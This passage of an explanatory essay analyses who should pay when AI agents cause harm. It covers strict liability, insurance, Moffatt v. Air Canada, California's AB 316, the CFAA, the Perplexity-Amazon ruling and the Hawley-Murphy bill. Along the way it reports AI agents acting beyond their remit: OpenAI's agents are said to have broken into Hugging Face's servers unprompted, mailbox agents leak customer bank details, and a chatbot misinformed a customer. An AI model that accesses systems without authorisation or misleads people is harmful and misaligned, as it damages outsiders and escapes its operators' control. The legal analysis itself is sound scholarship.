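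Strict liability still gives companies an incentive to test properly. A careful company and a careless one pay the same after an accident, but the careful one has fewer accidents. By the same arithmetic, if both can pay in full, the careful company expects to pay $100,000 a year and the careless one $500,000. This answers a common objection, made in The Business Times article *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, that companies lose that incentive if careful and careless ones pay the same.

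A negligence rule can also give a wealthy deployer a reason to buy the system, provided that courts recognise it as a reasonable precaution. But the deployer then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so outsiders bear an expected loss of $100,000 a year. If the agent brings in $250,000 a year, the deployer will keep running it after paying for the precaution, even though the full annual cost, including the harm to others, is $300,000. Strict liability would give the deployer a reason to stop, because it would have to pay for that harm too.

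Making the developer pay whatever the deployer cannot would solve much of the problem of deployers with few assets. In the example, the developer would have to cover up to $9.75 million, so the precaution would reduce its expected liability by $390,000. The developer could build the approval system into its service or refuse to supply deployers that don't have one. But it cannot easily tell whether a deployer's employee reads the emails she approves, and it cannot withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The case for developer liability is therefore strongest when the developer itself could have prevented the harm.

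### Insurance and a nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance would help victims of deployers that cannot pay. Before adding its own costs and profit, an insurer would charge $500,000 a year to cover the agent without the approval system and $100,000 with it. The deployer with $250,000 would have a good reason to buy the system, or to take away the permissions that make the agent risky. The car-rental business could expect a much lower premium if it let its mailbox agent only draft replies.

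This works only if the insurer checks that the precaution is in use and the policy covers most of the possible loss. With a limit of $1 million, the precaution would reduce the premium by only $40,000, so the deployer would not buy it. Insurers also lack reliable failure rates for agents, and one fault in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of deployers at once. Car accidents are much easier to insure because most happen independently.

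The US nuclear industry has an arrangement for losses too large for ordinary insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. Their liability is capped at the combined total of the two layers, roughly $16 billion. Keith reports in *Panel* (2026) that legal and technology experts discussed a similar scheme for catastrophic AI risks at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October.

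A fund of this kind could include the few companies that develop the most capable models, since enrolling every deployer would be unmanageable. Each member would have a reason to watch the others' safety, because it would help pay for their accidents. But the cap could discourage precautions. If the law capped liability at $4 million in the example, the precaution would save even a wealthy deployer only $160,000 and would no longer be worth buying. Victims would also bear any loss above the cap unless the government paid. Such a fund suits rare disasters better than leaked emails, and lawmakers should set any cap high enough that precautions still pay for themselves.

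### The defence that the agent acted alone

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. This was wrong, and the airline refused him the discount. Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia where, according to The Business Times, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and should be held responsible for what it had told him. In 2024 the tribunal called this argument "remarkable", rejected it and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

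In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The ruling therefore rests on negligence and does not show that a careful company would have to pay. Moffatt was also a customer who relied on a direct answer, which made his claim easier than a stranger's would be. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is a good reason not to argue again that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions.

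Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. In California, Y could not blame the agent for the break-in, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a midnight attack on a cloud provider.

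Srinivasan objects that when several companies' agents interact, AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence. The law seems to take it away from all of them, but it leaves open how to divide the damages among them.

### Intent under the US hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. A victim can also sue for compensation if the loss is at least $5,000, which Hugging Face could presumably show. But an agent's deployer may not have intended it to break into a computer, or even known that it did.

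Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests a way around this problem. One part of the Act covers a person who "recklessly causes damage", and the article argues that a company might fall under it by removing safeguards while leaving an agent connected to the outside world. However, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the prosecutor or victim must still prove that the person entered the computer intentionally. The Act also bars compensation claims for negligently designed software, so a victim could not claim simply because a developer had designed an agent carelessly.

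The Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that some legal experts expect any criminal case over the 2026 intrusions to face an extremely high burden. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau should pursue people who create such models to commit crimes. In the same article, a software company's security chief compares an agent's developer to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison is a good argument for making the developer pay compensation, but not for charging the developer with an intentional crime, since the tiger's owner did not intentionally attack anyone.

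In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered who "accesses" a computer when an agent acts for a user. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued, complaining that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts that in March a lower court ordered Perplexity to stop, holding that customers' permission could not replace Amazon's.

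The appeals court lifted that order, holding that the assistant "is a tool, not a person" under the Act and that the customers using it were the ones who accessed Amazon (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an agent. It expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, including for negligence. The law firm ZwillGen adds that the ruling leaves open whether a developer could control an agent closely enough to be the one accessing a computer.

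If the ruling means that a user accesses a computer when her agent does, a court might find that Alice accessed Z's servers. She would have a good defence because she did not do so intentionally, but Z would then get nothing from her under the Act. No customer was involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI launched the agents itself, so it is the most obvious party to treat as having accessed Hugging Face's servers, and any case under the Act would probably depend on its intent.

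A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's hacking and unfair-competition laws, and OpenAI is contesting the suit. The Ninth Circuit has said that California's hacking law focuses on the person "accessing or causing the access", so the nonprofit could argue that OpenAI caused its agents' access. But according to the law firm Dickinson Wright, such state laws generally also require intentional or knowing conduct. Florida's attorney general has brought a separate case, largely about consumer protection.

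### The Hawley-Murphy bill, clause by clause

On 1 October 2026, Senators Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which is meant to close this gap. MeriTalk summarises the Act's main provisions.

**Operators.** The bill would apply parts of the CFAA to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Prosecutors would apparently no longer have to prove that the operator intended the break-in. But an agent has no legal state of mind, so it is unclear whose recklessness counts. Hawley describes users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). If the operator's recklessness is what counts, Alice would probably be safe, but a business that gave an agent stolen passwords and left it running would not.

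**Developers** would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Developers of advanced models now measure hacking skill before release, so few could claim ignorance, and most cases would depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. This standard resembles negligence, which is a normal basis for compensation but an unusual one for prison. When Hawley describes the criminal part, he mentions only companies that know what their agents can do, and that narrower version would be easier to defend.

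The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. They could act before anyone suffers a large loss, and on behalf of victims whose individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit.

Hawley says his proposal would also increase criminal penalties. Murphy wants the heads of large AI companies to develop AI responsibly or "face prison time". That threat could affect a director even if the company is too poor to pay damages, but it might also discourage executives from writing down what they know about an agent's risks.

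The bill concerns hacking, so it would not cover a mailbox agent that sends a customer's bank details to a stranger, or one that charges £4,800 for a £48 mirror. It had not become law when Dickinson Wright described it on 9 November. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion article against the proposal, describes it as unlikely to advance in the current Congress. If the bill has not passed when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the senators would have to reintroduce it.

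### Contracts that pass the risk on

A contract can sensibly divide risk between companies that both understand it. IMDA gives the example of a business whose agent buys goods and whose staff review the purchases weekly. The business could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. Its suppliers would know about the risk and could charge for it.

Contracts work less well when one party writes all the terms. One large provider's updated terms make customers "solely responsible" for an AI's mistakes, and a small business can usually only accept such terms or go elsewhere. The Singapore group feared that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the end user with the whole risk. Singapore already limits some unfair terms. The AI LEAD Act, which Congress has not passed, has a part on "unconscionable liability limitations".

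A contract between a provider and its customer does not normally take away the claim of an outsider who never signed it. She can sue the provider for negligence or a defective product even if the customer has agreed to accept all liability. A disclaimer may still hurt her case indirectly. The Singapore group noted that it might affect whether a court finds that the provider owed a duty of care.

Whom outsiders can sue matters more to them than how the companies have divided the risk. Suppose an agent does $10 million of harm to an outsider, and the deployer, which has only $250,000, has promised to reimburse the provider for any damages. If a court orders the provider to pay the outsider, the provider bears at least $9.75 million of the loss, because the deployer can't reimburse more than it has. If the law lets the outsider claim only from the deployer, the outsider bears that loss instead.

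### Existing law, new duties and the fear of a chill

Most of the Singapore group thought that ordinary contract and negligence law could handle many cases, with some adaptation. Courts have long dealt with complicated machines and with several defendants who blame each other. They can adjust their rules as they learn how agents fail, whereas a statute written now may suit only current products. Aaron Rieke, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, told the October panel that lawyers would pursue the company rather than the model.

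The weakness of this view is that finding out what the law is is expensive. Someone who loses $3,000 to identity thieves will not pay experts to examine a model's training, and if victims like her never sue, courts get few chances to adapt their rules. Existing law also leaves gaps, such as limits on claims for financial loss. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) considers these gaps especially serious in the case of model developers.

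A modest law could require companies to keep the records that victims need, and presume that a company's carelessness caused the harm if the company destroyed them. It could also create a cheap procedure for small claims. A stronger law could make a business pay, without proof of fault, for harm its agent does to outsiders, and require the business to carry insurance where the agent's permissions allow large losses. Courts would divide the cost between deployer and developer after the victim had been paid.

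RedState warns that heavy liability would discourage American AI development while the United States competes with China. It compares the Hawley-Murphy bill to making a car manufacturer pay when robbers use its car to escape. The comparison is fair when a criminal deliberately directs an agent, and a developer with reasonable safeguards should have a defence in that case. It does not fit the Hugging Face attack, in which the developer's own agents acted without a criminal directing them.

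The worry that liability will discourage development is a serious one. A small developer may have to spend heavily on lawyers even if it wins, and the threat of prison over an unclear standard could stop useful work as well as reckless work. Lawmakers can reduce both problems by defining which safeguards count as reasonable, and by reserving criminal penalties for people who knew about a danger and ignored it. But liability is meant to discourage some products, and the country doesn't lose a valuable one when a company abandons an agent because it earns less than the harm it does to strangers.

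Competition with China is also a weaker reason than it seems for leaving American victims uncompensated. A duty on deployers in the United States would apply whether their agents ran on an American model or a Chinese one. The AI LEAD Act also covers the registration of foreign providers, which could make it easier to bring claims against them. American developers would still face more lawsuits at home than rivals that sell only abroad, so they would be at some disadvantage.
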